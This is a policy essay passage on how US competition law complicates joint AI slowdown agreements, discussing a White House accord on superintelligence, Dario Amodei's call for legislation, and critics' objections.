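American competition law makes an agreement to slow down riskier than halting alone. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protections for joint research cover such agreements only partly, so the firm stresses involving the government and possibly getting a new exemption from Congress. Amodei's plan includes a waiver for the same reason.

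A company can still decide on its own to halt and publish its reasons. It can also promise to match its rivals' protections, as Anthropic does, without negotiating with them. Directors should be much more careful about private conversations with rivals over release dates or the length of a pause, even if everyone's only concern is safety.

The closest thing to a joint agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help a company notice a danger, but they do not commit it to slowing down. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that ignored it while a rival halted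 would risk only its reputation.

Two months later, Amodei was asking for legislation, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Besides the waiting period, he wants risk assessments before training or internal deployment, and independent tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such a law would address much of the argument against stopping alone, at least among American companies, because rivals would have to meet the same conditions.

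Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Others suspect that Anthropic would benefit too much. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. *The American Conservative* argues that costly rules would protect large companies from start-ups. Congress could reduce that danger by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models and preventing those developers from choosing the regulator's staff.
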